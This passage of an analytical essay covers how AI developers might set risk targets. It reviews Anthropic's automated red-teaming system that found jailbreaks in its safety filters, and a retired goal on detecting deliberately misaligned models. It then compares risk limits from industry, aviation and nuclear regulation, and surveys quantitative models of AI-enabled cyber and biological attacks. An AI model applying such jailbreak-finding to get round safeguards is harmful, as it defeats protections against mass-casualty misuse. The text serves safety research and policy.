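Anthropic completed the goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran between April 20 and September 11. The comparison used eight questions from the bounties and three generations of the filters that protect its products, which made 24 pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic judged that the findings met its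 test and removed the goal from the Roadmap on October 19.

This is strong evidence that the system is good at finding weaknesses. If the system and the best human had been equally likely to win each pair, the chance of 23 wins and no losses would be about 1 in 8 million. The pairs aren't independent, since each question appears three times, but even eight wins on eight questions would have a chance of only 1 in 256. The system also faced the best submission each time, which is harder to beat than a typical one. Its speed could let Anthropic test each new filter before release.

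However, the comparison is narrower than the original goal, which covered chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic reported results only for biological ones. A system could also beat the best submission on each question without finding everything the participants found. For example, a hundred people might discover ten unrelated ways around a filter, and a system that found one better way would win the comparison but miss those ten. Anthropic did not explain in its update how it scored submissions, but it plans to publish a longer account.

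The result also does not measure a fall in risk. Finding a jailbreak reduces risk only if the company then fixes the weakness and attackers can't easily find another. Until then, the result, if anything, reflects badly on the filters, because all three generations had weaknesses that the system could exploit at least as well as the best human had. To show that risk had fallen, Anthropic would need to measure how often new attacks succeeded before and after its repairs, and then estimate how many real attackers those repairs would stop.

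### Goals that Anthropic postponed, retired or dropped

Anthropic has been less successful with some other goals, and has published its reasons for changing them. In April, it promised that by May 15 it would produce an inventory of what it would need to run its main systems under extreme security, including isolated networks. On May 5, it moved the deadline to September 30 because it had shifted the staff and money to more general security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. Early discussions had also made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October, it reported that it had created the inventory and prototypes and had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had not focused on physical security controls, which the original goal included.

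Anthropic considered setting a goal on data retention but decided against it. Some customers have agreements under which the company keeps none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic finished an internal report on the problem on March 29, ahead of its April 1 deadline, and promised that within six weeks it would either publish a new goal or announce that there would be none. On May 5 it announced that there would be none, explaining that it had started a major project on data retention and that other internal processes would put enough pressure on staff without a public deadline.

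The clearest case of a goal that Anthropic partly missed concerns Claude's Constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic set a deadline of October 1, 2026 to check its training data systematically against the document and to test thoroughly whether its methods could detect a misaligned model. It retired the goal on October 19. It had tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, but "not as extensively" as it had intended. It had also stopped checking the training data routinely because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. Anthropic now wants to reconsider which alignment goals are most effective.

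Anthropic labelled the goal "retired" instead of grading it as met, partly met or missed, although its own account shows that the company fell short on at least one part. It had planned the goal as part of its preparations for AI that can automate research. Stopping a check that finds nothing new may still be sensible.

Anthropic thought that such AI might arrive as soon as early 2027 and expected to have met most of the Roadmap's goals by then. In November 2026, it declared that its threshold for automated research had been crossed. Its deadlines for monitoring all critical AI development inside the company and for automating investigations of attacks, which had seemed achievable in February, were still seven weeks away.

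### The case for judgement, and how it goes wrong

The main argument for setting targets by judgement is that it is faster. Anthropic could start work on its red-teaming system in February without first estimating how many people want to build biological weapons. A shared date also helps departments coordinate, and a goal such as "beat the bug bounty" doesn't imply that anyone knows the remaining risk precisely. Soft goals may also make a company more candid. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that its older policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could have triggered costly safeguards or a pause.

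The same flexibility lets people choose targets that are too easy. Officials who expect to be judged by the share of targets they meet have a reason to prefer a target of 10 percent improvement to one of "better than the best". But easy targets don't guarantee success. The Nation's Health reported that halfway through the decade to 2020, the country had met 21 percent of its measurable targets, while 11 percent of the measures were getting worse.

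A company can also word a goal so that failure is almost impossible. By January 15, 2027, Anthropic will either publish a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to, so it can meet this goal without proposing anything.

Targets set by judgement can also suffer from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number is already available. A percentage improvement starts from the current level, however bad that is, and old targets can outlast the reasons for them. Healthy People's 2030 target for household food insecurity is 6 percent. Blakey and colleagues trace it to a 1999 plan to halve food insecurity, which the programme used for its 2010 target and then kept. A safety team that starts from last year's jailbreak rate may likewise debate whether to cut it by 10 or 20 percent when a cut of 80 percent is needed.

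Developers may also revise a target after missing it, so outsiders need to be able to see the earlier version. Anthropic handles this well by keeping old versions of its goals in a public archive and giving the date and reason for each change. It even recorded the correction of a mistyped deadline. Without these records, few outsiders would have known that part of the Constitution goal was unfinished.

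Healthy People goes further by fixing the rules for grading in advance. Talih and Huang set out the conditions for grading a measure as "target met", "improving", "little or no detectable change" or "getting worse", so the people who set a target can't decide afterwards that a small improvement was enough. Healthy People's experts must also justify every core target in writing, and give an additional justification if they depart from the method in the flowchart.

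Anthropic could have specified in February how many questions it would use for the red-teaming goal, how it would score each jailbreak, and how many wins would count as success. The phrase "more substantial in aggregate" left all three to the company's judgement after it had seen the results. A score of 23 to 0 would probably have passed any reasonable test, but 14 to 10 would have been much harder to grade fairly.

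## Calculating a target from a tolerable level of risk

Engineers who protect chemical plants work in the opposite direction from Healthy People. They decide how often a harm may happen, estimate how often it would happen without protection, and calculate how much protection they need:

risk-reduction factor = yearly frequency of harm without safeguards ÷ tolerable yearly frequency.

Suppose a pressure vessel without protection would burst and kill someone once in 20 years, and the company will tolerate one such death in 10,000 years. The risk must then be reduced by a factor of 0.05 ÷ 0.0001 = 500. If an automatic shutdown system provides all the protection, it may fail no more than 1 in 500 of the times it is needed. If the vessel also has a relief valve that works nine times in ten, and the two devices fail independently, the valve reduces the risk by a factor of 10 and the shutdown system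 needs to reduce it by a factor of only 50.

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts such systems into four safety integrity levels. For a system that has to act no more than about once a year, the levels are:

| Level | Risk-reduction factor | Chance of failure when needed | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 90 to 99 percent |
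| 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 99 to 99.9 percent |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.9 to 99.99 percent |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 99.99 to 99.999 percent |

A shutdown system that must reduce risk by a factor of 500 belongs in level 2. With the relief valve in place, level 1 is enough. A higher level also requires stricter design and checking methods, so a manufacturer can't claim it based on a low failure rate alone.

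Engineers prefer factors to percentages because large differences in risk are hard to see in percentages. Raising a reduction from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one percentage point but removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The Open University advises people who communicate risk to make sure their audience understands this scale.

### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from a short calculation that British regulators made in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the steps:

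1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10 percent of them were due to the aircraft's systems, which makes one per ten million hours.
3. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 system failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share.

The limit for each failure is therefore

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Only the accident rate came from past records. According to *AMJ 25.1309*, the equivalent European guidance, it seemed reasonable that systems in new aircraft should not cause serious accidents more often than systems had in the past. The 10 percent was a rough estimate, and the 100 was chosen for convenience, because without it nobody could have told whether an aircraft met the limit until engineers had analysed every system and added up the results.

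The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe. It also requires that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't let manufacturers use a calculation to dismiss a failure that experience shows can occur. The FAA says the figure isn't a goal for the accident rate.

A limit per flight hour allows more accidents as people fly more. At a limit of one per ten million hours, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year could have five severe accidents a year from its systems, and one that flies twice as much could have ten. The limit in the invented case, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, doesn't grow with use. An AI developer that set a limit per million conversations, as aviation does per flight hour, could meet it every year while the total risk rose with use.

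### Nuclear power and the British limits

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, set its safety goals in the 1980s by comparing reactors with the risks people already face. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the limit for prompt deaths is 5 in 10 million a year. The NRC wanted the added risk to be small enough that living near a reactor would be no special cause for concern, and 0.1 percent was its judgement of how small that is.

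Reactor accidents kill people too rarely for anyone to check these goals by counting deaths. NRC staff therefore use limits on earlier events. Core damage should occur no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release of radioactive material no more than once in 100,000. These limits are proxies, but models of how accidents unfold connect them to deaths. xAI never made such a connection for its 1 in 20 figure. Even so, NRC (1997) acknowledged that its staff had not stated how confident they were when they applied the goals. The goals are policy, not regulation, but they influence decisions such as whether to require improvements at existing plants.

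The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses two limits. Above the upper one a risk is unacceptable, and below the lower one it is broadly acceptable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, gives these figures:

| Limit | Yearly chance | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, upper limit | 1 in 1,000 | The most that a large group of workers could just tolerate for much of their working lives |
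| Death of a member of the public, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 | Ten times stricter, because others impose the risk on them |
| Death of anyone, lower limit | 1 in 1 million | Very small beside the total risk of death, about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime |
| One accident killing 50 or more people, upper limit | 1 in 5,000 | What HSE judged society would tolerate near the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames |

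HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains that a risk between the two limits is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the invented case, a developer that had reached 1 in 10,000 would still have to add another filter if it halved the risk at little cost. Critics say this rule is vague and encourages excessive caution.

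AI developers can't simply borrow the limits for individuals. Suppose the attack in the invented case would kill 1,000 people in a country of 50 million. Without any safeguards, the model would add a yearly risk of death for the average resident of

1/100 × 1,000/50,000,000 = 1 in 5 million.

This is below HSE's lower limit, so the unguarded model would count as broadly acceptable even though it added a 1 percent annual chance of a thousand deaths. Only a limit on large events addresses the danger that worries AI developers.

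Regulators disagree widely about what that limit should be. Koessler and colleagues collected several figures, and the table shows how much protection each would require if the risk without safeguards were 1 in 100 a year.

| Limit for an event with 1,000 deaths | Yearly chance | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances: unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| UK, transport of dangerous substances: acceptable below | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 |
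| Dutch nuclear industry | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels: unacceptable above | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels: acceptable below | 1 in 100 billion | 1 billion |

The Dutch limit is so low because it reflects a special aversion to large accidents. When the number of deaths rises a hundredfold, the permitted probability falls by a factor of 10,000. The invented case's figure of 1 in 10,000 would be right at the UK's limit for hazardous transport and 100,000 times the Swiss limit for a tunnel. A developer could therefore justify almost any target by choosing which precedent to follow.

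### The factor in the invented case

If the limit is 1 in 10,000, a single developer needs to reduce risk by a factor of 100. The required reduction is larger if several developers share the limit, or if the risk without safeguards may be higher than estimated.

| Assumption | Unguarded risk, each | Allowance, each | Factor | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99 percent |
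| Five developers with equal shares | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 500 | 99.8 percent |
| The same, with unguarded risk ten times higher | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50,000 | 5,000 | 99.98 percent |

Under IEC 61508, a factor of 5,000 would fall in level 3.

The last row assumes that the developers want to meet the limit even if the high estimate is right. They could instead use an average. If they think there is a 90 percent chance that the unguarded risk is 1 in 100 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 10, the average is 1.9 percent, and each developer needs to reduce the risk by a factor of 950. The choice between 950 and 5,000 depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. The FAA handles the same problem by asking manufacturers who can't validate an important assumption to build in extra caution or show that the conclusion would hold anyway. For a mass-casualty attack, the more cautious figure seems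 the better starting point.

### Proposals for AI developers

Developers have not adopted such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one framework 0 percent on whether it stated its risk tolerance fully in numbers. The framework mentioned the possibility of "millions of deaths" but gave no probability for it.

*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post by the research organisation SaferAI, describes an argument about a company's safeguards. One person says they are too weak because an attack that kills more than a million people is quite likely. Another puts the chance at 5 percent and considers that acceptable, believing that inaction is at least as risky. They disagree about both the probability and how much risk is tolerable, and no test of the model's capabilities would settle the second.

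When Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk limit to help set capability thresholds, they are in effect using the formula in reverse. A company would map the paths from a model's capabilities to harm and set the threshold at the level of capability where the risk would exceed the limit. Suppose one of the five developers trusts its safeguards to supply a factor of 100 and no more. With an allowance of 1 in 50,000, the highest unguarded risk it can accept is

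100 × 1/50,000 = 1 in 500.

It would then look for test results that indicate a model has reached this level, and require stronger safeguards before going further.

Campos and colleagues treat the tolerated risk as a budget. A developer that wants a better coding model, for example, could allocate more of its budget to cyberattacks and less to other dangers. It would then pair each capability threshold with the controls needed to stay within the budget. In their fictional example, once a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent. If the developer can't put the necessary controls in place, it must pause development.

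Campos and colleagues suggest choosing the tests by surveying experts in several rounds. The experts might identify a task and estimate that a model able to do it would raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. Scores on such tasks could be translated into a level of risk, unlike most benchmark scores. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking scores to risk is still difficult.

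The two proposals differ most in how binding the number is. Campos and colleagues treat it as a limit that a developer must not exceed, while Koessler and colleagues treat it, for now, as one consideration among several.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* adds a practical test: several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold. It also recommends starting with a small number of scenarios, because a complete model of the risk would be extremely hard to build. A developer that does this should tighten its limit to leave room for the scenarios it didn't model. If three kinds of attack already account for all the risk it tolerates, any risk from other kinds will push the total above the tolerable level.

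### Who decides what is tolerable

A company that sets its own limit decides how much risk to impose on people who have no say and may never use its product. Both proposals would therefore have regulators set the limit, and Campos and colleagues want the process to be democratically legitimate.

HSE's experience is somewhat encouraging. It received more than 150 responses when it consulted the public on its criteria, and most were favourable. It reported that no one had identified an area where the criteria would cause difficulties. But many responses were joint replies from interested organisations, and HSE was setting limits for workplaces in one country. People use AI models all over the world, and an attack could happen in a country whose government had no part in setting the limit.

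Campos and colleagues reply that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, so until regulators act, it is better for companies to state that level. They would also require a company to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. This seems right, because people can object to a published number. Their example of a possible limit is a 10 percent yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Over ten years at that rate, the chance of at least one such event would be 65 percent. The figure only illustrates the format, but a company that seriously proposed it would have to defend it.

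### Sharing the allowance

Equal shares are simple, but they place very different burdens on developers whose models differ. Suppose one of the five developers has a model with an unguarded risk of 3 in 100, and the other four have models with an unguarded risk of 1 in 200 each. With equal shares, the first developer must reduce its risk by a factor of 1,500 and the others by a factor of 250. If each share is instead proportional to the developer's unguarded risk, all five must reduce their risk by a factor of 500, but the developer with the most dangerous model gets 60 percent of the allowance. Equal shares therefore give developers a better reason to avoid building dangerous models. They also have to be recalculated when a competitor arrives. With a sixth developer, each share falls to 1 in 60,000.

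In aviation and spaceflight, a risk allowance is divided among failures or scenarios within one machine, whose design a single company controls. For rocket launches, American regulators once limited the risk from debris, toxic releases and blast separately, at 30 in a million each. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is almost the same as the earlier total of 90 but lets the operator decide where to reduce risk. An AI developer could divide its own allowance this way, but dividing an allowance among rival developers requires a body that can enforce the division.

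Without enforcement, one developer can use up everyone's allowance. If four developers meet their limit of 1 in 50,000 and the fifth releases a model without safeguards, the total added risk is about 1 in 99, roughly a hundred times the tolerated level. Attackers may also switch from the guarded models to the unguarded one, in which case the careful developers' efforts would prevent few attacks. Shares can't keep the total within the limit in this situation, but they still show which developer is responsible for the excess.

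### Whether benefits count

According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, HSE accepts that people must balance safety against the benefits they would give up for it. For example, an AI model could speed up medical research, and a limit that ignored this benefit might lead to more deaths than it prevented. The document also notes that society may want to control risks that it considers unfair.

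But directly comparing lives saved with lives lost could justify large risks. If the attack in the invented case would kill 1,000 people, the unguarded model would cause an average of 10 deaths a year. A developer that expected its model to save 50 lives a year through new medicines could argue for releasing it without safeguards. That argument fails if a guarded model would provide nearly all the same medicines. It also doesn't account for the possibility that the people put at risk are not the people who benefit.

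Koessler and colleagues recommend considering benefits when setting the limit. They read HSE's guidance as excluding benefits when a company applies the limit, so the company can't justify a risk above the limit by citing its product's benefits. Excluding benefits at that stage matters because a company assessing a finished model has a strong reason to overestimate the model's benefits.

Measuring the benefits is also difficult. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit should justify one expected death by studying aviation, which has good data and an excellent safety record. They measured benefit by company revenue. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery, which may earn the developer little.

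The drawbacks of safeguards are easier to take into account. Reducing the risk by a factor of 100 cuts the expected deaths in the example from 10 a year to 0.1. Raising the factor to 1,000 would prevent only another 0.09 deaths a year on average. HSE's rule might not require the extra filters if they blocked many legitimate biologists and the risk was already below the upper limit.

### Industries with accident records

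Aviation regulators had an accident record to start from, but AI developers have to estimate the numerator of the formula without one. AI safeguards also face attackers who adapt, unlike the shutdown system on a pressure vessel. An attacker who fails to get past a filter can try something else or tell others what worked.

Even in industries with good safety records, engineers don't quantify every risk. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put numbers on flight crew errors. It also exempts some cabin safety equipment from its probability limits, because too many factors affect how an evacuation unfolds, and requires particular design features instead. IEC 61508 addresses software design errors mainly by prescribing how engineers must develop and check the software. A jailbreak is more like these cases than like a valve wearing out, because people deliberately exploit a flaw that was there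 from the start.

Developers could therefore combine a risk limit with rules that don't depend on a probability. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A developer could likewise require that no single jailbreak get a model to help with every step of making a weapon. Testers can look for a jailbreak that does so without knowing how many attackers there are.

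*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* answers that nuclear risk estimates were also poor at first. Producing them forced experts to publish their methods and face criticism, which improved both the estimates and the reactors. This is a good reason to start estimating AI risk, but the estimates may improve more slowly because developers replace their models within months, whereas a reactor runs for decades, long enough for engineers to compare their predictions with how its parts fail. Some knowledge would still apply to new models, such as how many groups try to obtain pathogens and where they usually fail. Koessler and colleagues also suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve the estimates.

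To counter a company's incentive to underestimate its risk, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking a different assessor about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that no one person can control the overall estimate. This helps against deliberate manipulation, but not if the assessors are all too optimistic. If five assessors each estimate a probability at half its true value, multiplying their estimates gives an overall probability that is 1/32 of the true one.

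These weaknesses are good reasons not to base decisions on a risk limit alone, but a company that also weighs other factors keeps a great deal of freedom. Koessler and colleagues would let the company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability brings large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. Yet a limit set in advance is supposed to rule out such exceptions.

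They also describe a stricter arrangement, in which exceeding the limit has a fixed consequence less severe than an automatic ban. The company might have to pay for further tests by outsiders, or notify its board or a regulator, who could be able to veto the release. If one of the five developers estimated its remaining risk at 1 in 20,000, above its allowance of 1 in 50,000, it could still argue that the estimate was too pessimistic, but would have to convince someone else of this.

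## Estimating the risk before safeguards

The 1 in 100 in the invented case has so far been an assumption. A developer has no accident record to draw on, so it has to build such a figure from smaller estimates, which together form a risk model.

### From a scenario to a probability

The analyst first chooses a scenario narrow enough to estimate, such as a small group that uses a chatbot to make and release a chemical weapon. The analyst then estimates how many groups might try, how often each would try, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much harm a successful attack would do. These invented figures would produce the 1 in 100:

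| Factor | Without the model | With the unguarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that want to carry out the attack | 10 | 20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of getting the materials | 20 percent | 22 percent |
| Chance of then making a working weapon | 5 percent | 25 percent |
| Chance of then releasing it successfully | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.001 | 0.011 |

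The last row is the product of the others. With the model, for example, it is

20 × 0.1 × 0.22 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.011.

The model adds 0.010 attacks a year, or about a 1 in 100 chance of an extra attack each year. If each attack kills 1,000 people, the model adds an average of 10 deaths a year.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the 25 percent applies only to groups that already have the materials. Using the success rate of all groups, including those that never got the materials, would count the difficulty of getting them twice.

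A trial with volunteers could help estimate the 25 percent. Court records and past plots might indicate how many groups existed before the model, but they can't show how many more would form because a capable model made an attack look feasible. That increase, from 10 groups to 20, doubles the risk in the right-hand column.

### How uncertainty grows

Suppose the analyst is 90 percent sure that each of the five figures in the right-hand column is correct to within a factor of 3. The 25 percent, for instance, could be as low as 8 percent or as high as 75. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out. On a logarithmic scale the squares of the errors add up, so the product is uncertain by a factor of

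3^√5 ≈ 12.

The added risk could therefore be anywhere from about 1 in 1,200 to 12 in 100. To meet the limit of 1 in 10,000, the safeguards would have to reduce the risk by a factor of about 9 at the low end of this range and about 1,200 at the high end.

If the errors are all in the same direction, as they might be if one pessimistic analyst chose every figure, the product could be wrong by a factor of as much as 3⁵ = 243. If the errors are independent, measuring one step perfectly leaves four uncertain figures and reduces the combined factor only from 12 to 9.

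Uncertainty also raises the average. If an estimate of 1 in 100 is 12 times too low, it understates the risk by 11 percentage points, but if it is 12 times too high, it overstates the risk by less than 1 point. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average of the possible values is about 3 in 100, three times the middle value. A developer that planned for the average would need safeguards that reduce risk by a factor of 300 instead of 100.

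### Trees and networks

A simple chain has only one route to the attack and one outcome. Engineers use three kinds of diagram to relax these limits.

A fault tree starts with the harm and traces it back to its causes, which makes room for alternative routes. Suppose a group has a 15 percent chance of buying the materials and an independent 8 percent chance of stealing them. The chance that at least one route works is

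0.15 + 0.08 − (0.15 × 0.08) = 0.218,

which is the 22 percent in the table.

An event tree starts with one event and branches forward to its possible outcomes. Suppose doctors recognise the weapon's effects early in 60 percent of attacks, and 200 people die in each. In the other 40 percent, they recognise the effects late, and 2,200 die. The average is 1,000 deaths per attack, but the tree also shows a 40 percent chance that an attack kills 2,200.

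A Bayesian network represents which quantities depend on which others, so that new evidence about one updates the estimates of those that depend on it. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be a good or a poor laboratory guide, and two steps of an attack each succeed 40 percent of the time with a good guide and 10 percent with a poor one. If the steps are otherwise independent, both succeed 16 percent of the time with a good guide and 1 percent with a poor one, for an average of 8.5 percent. Multiplying each step's average success rate of 25 percent would give only 6.25 percent, because it ignores that both steps depend on the same guide. If a test then showed that the model was a good guide, the estimate would rise to 16 percent.

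### Asking experts for the numbers

Where data are missing, analysts turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probabilities from experts and combining them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used a version with four stages:

1. Each expert works alone and gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, a level of confidence that the truth lies between them, and reasons.
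2. The experts discuss their differences with a facilitator.
3. Each expert revises the estimates alone.
4. The analyst combines the revised estimates.

Having experts make their first estimates alone keeps a senior or talkative colleague from influencing them. Discussing the estimates afterward can reveal that two experts understood a question differently, or bring out a fact that only one of them knew.

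The procedure doesn't remove every mistake. One expert surveyed by Murray and colleagues gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the starting figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer regardless of how capable the AI was assumed to be.

The analyst can weight all experts equally or give more weight to those who do better on test questions with known answers. Suppose three experts estimate a yearly risk at 0.1, 1 and 5 percent. With equal weights, the average is 2.0 percent. If their test results earn them weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the average falls to 0.86 percent. Weighting by test results improves the estimate only if skill at the test questions carries over to estimating the risk itself. For rare catastrophes, nobody can check this directly, because the true answer may not be known for decades.

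### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to the most capable states spying on other governments. The team chose realistic scenarios that were common in the past and in which AI had a meaningful chance to help.

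The models multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success, and the damage in dollars. To estimate the probability of success, the team split each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 attacker tactics such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. They kept only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack. They decided against mapping every route through a typical company's network because data at that level were too sparse and no single network could represent all the others.

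The researchers first estimated the risk without AI from past data and had an expert review each model. To connect an AI's test scores to the factors, they examined about two dozen benchmarks and chose Cybench, which contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked experts to imagine an AI that could complete a particular task and all the easier ones, and to estimate how likely an attacker with this AI would be to succeed at a given step.

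An expert might answer 30 percent for an easy task and 45 percent for a hard one. When a developer tests a new model, the hardest task it completes determines which answer to use. This lets the developer convert a benchmark score into a risk estimate, but the conversion depends entirely on the experts' judgement. It is also indirect, because neither benchmark tests social engineering, the skill of tricking people, even though the largest increase from the AI of the time was in the amateurs' fraudulent emails.

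The procedure takes a lot of work. For ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty, or 50 sets of estimates per round. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. To combine their answers, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Drawing each set of values from a single expert preserves any tendency that expert has to be pessimistic about everything. Treating the factors as independent would hide that tendency.

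The nine experts estimated only this scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five imaginary experts, and one human checked the results for implausible values. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's. Murray and colleagues therefore suspect that the estimates for the other eight scenarios may understate the risk.

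In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected yearly damage. An AI that could complete every task in both benchmarks would increase it further. The increase came from more attacks in some scenarios and from a higher chance of success in others.

The expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But its ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which removed some of the most damaging possibilities and so lowered the average. Part of the apparent fall may therefore come from how the language model expressed uncertainty.

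Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. A developer also can't compare the output directly with a limit on catastrophes, because frequent small losses and rare large ones can produce the same expected damage.

The models suit this step in one respect, because they assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities. Murray and colleagues left out safeguards because they reasoned that determined attackers could still get around them. They suggest accounting for safeguards later by multiplying the risk by the chance that an attacker gains unrestricted access.

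### The Forecasting Research Institute's biological risk study

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, researchers skipped the chain and asked about the outcome itself. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of whom had doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The question was how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how the answer would change if AI reached certain abilities. The median answers from the experts were:

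| Situation | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3 percent |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5 percent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 percent |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4 percent |

The 0.3 percent is the experts' forecast of the risk in 2028 with whatever AI they expected to exist by then, not the risk in a world without AI.

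The safeguards cut the total risk from 1.25 percent to 0.4 percent, a reduction of 68 percent. They cut the added risk, meaning the risk above the 0.3 percent forecast, from 0.95 percentage points to 0.10, a reduction of 89 percent. The 0.4 percent figure is not comparable with the 1.5 percent figure because they belong to different scenarios.

The 89 percent figure is imprecise because it depends on a small difference between two medians. The reduction would be 95 percent if the risk with safeguards were 0.35 percent, and 84 percent if it were 0.45 percent. A developer also couldn't take credit for the whole reduction. Besides measures against jailbreaks and a requirement that companies keep the weights of their most capable models private, the package included laws in major economies that would make companies selling synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. Even with the whole package,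 the added risk falls by a factor of only 9.5, while the developer in the invented case needs a factor of 100.

Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecast was right, the yearly risk should have been heading towards 1.5 percent by then.

A later survey found no such increase. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a slightly broader event, which also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was again 0.3 percent. The participants were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that forecasters don't always raise their estimates when a condition they had linked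 to higher risk comes true. They may have decided that a written test is weak evidence of laboratory skill.

The same group then learned the result of a trial in which AI had not measurably helped novices with laboratory work. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. For a hypothetical future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the full group's median estimate was 0.7 percent. They therefore expected a large gain in laboratory skill to produce a much smaller increase in risk.

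The medians don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. Parry and colleagues have to choose one number from this range, as does a developer that uses their median.

Their survey also suggests how weighting forecasters by performance might change the estimate. Virologists, who knew most about the work, predicted that 40 percent of novices with AI would complete the trial's main tasks. Superforecasters predicted 16 percent, and the actual figure was about 5 percent. Parry and colleagues ranked all the forecasters on 12 questions whose answers had become known and looked at the top fifth. This group's median estimate of the risk was 0.18 percent before the result and 0.10 percent after it, well below the median for all the forecasters.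 But the group had only 15 people, and predicting how novices will do in a laboratory is a different task from predicting how many people will attempt mass murder.

### One overall question or many small ones

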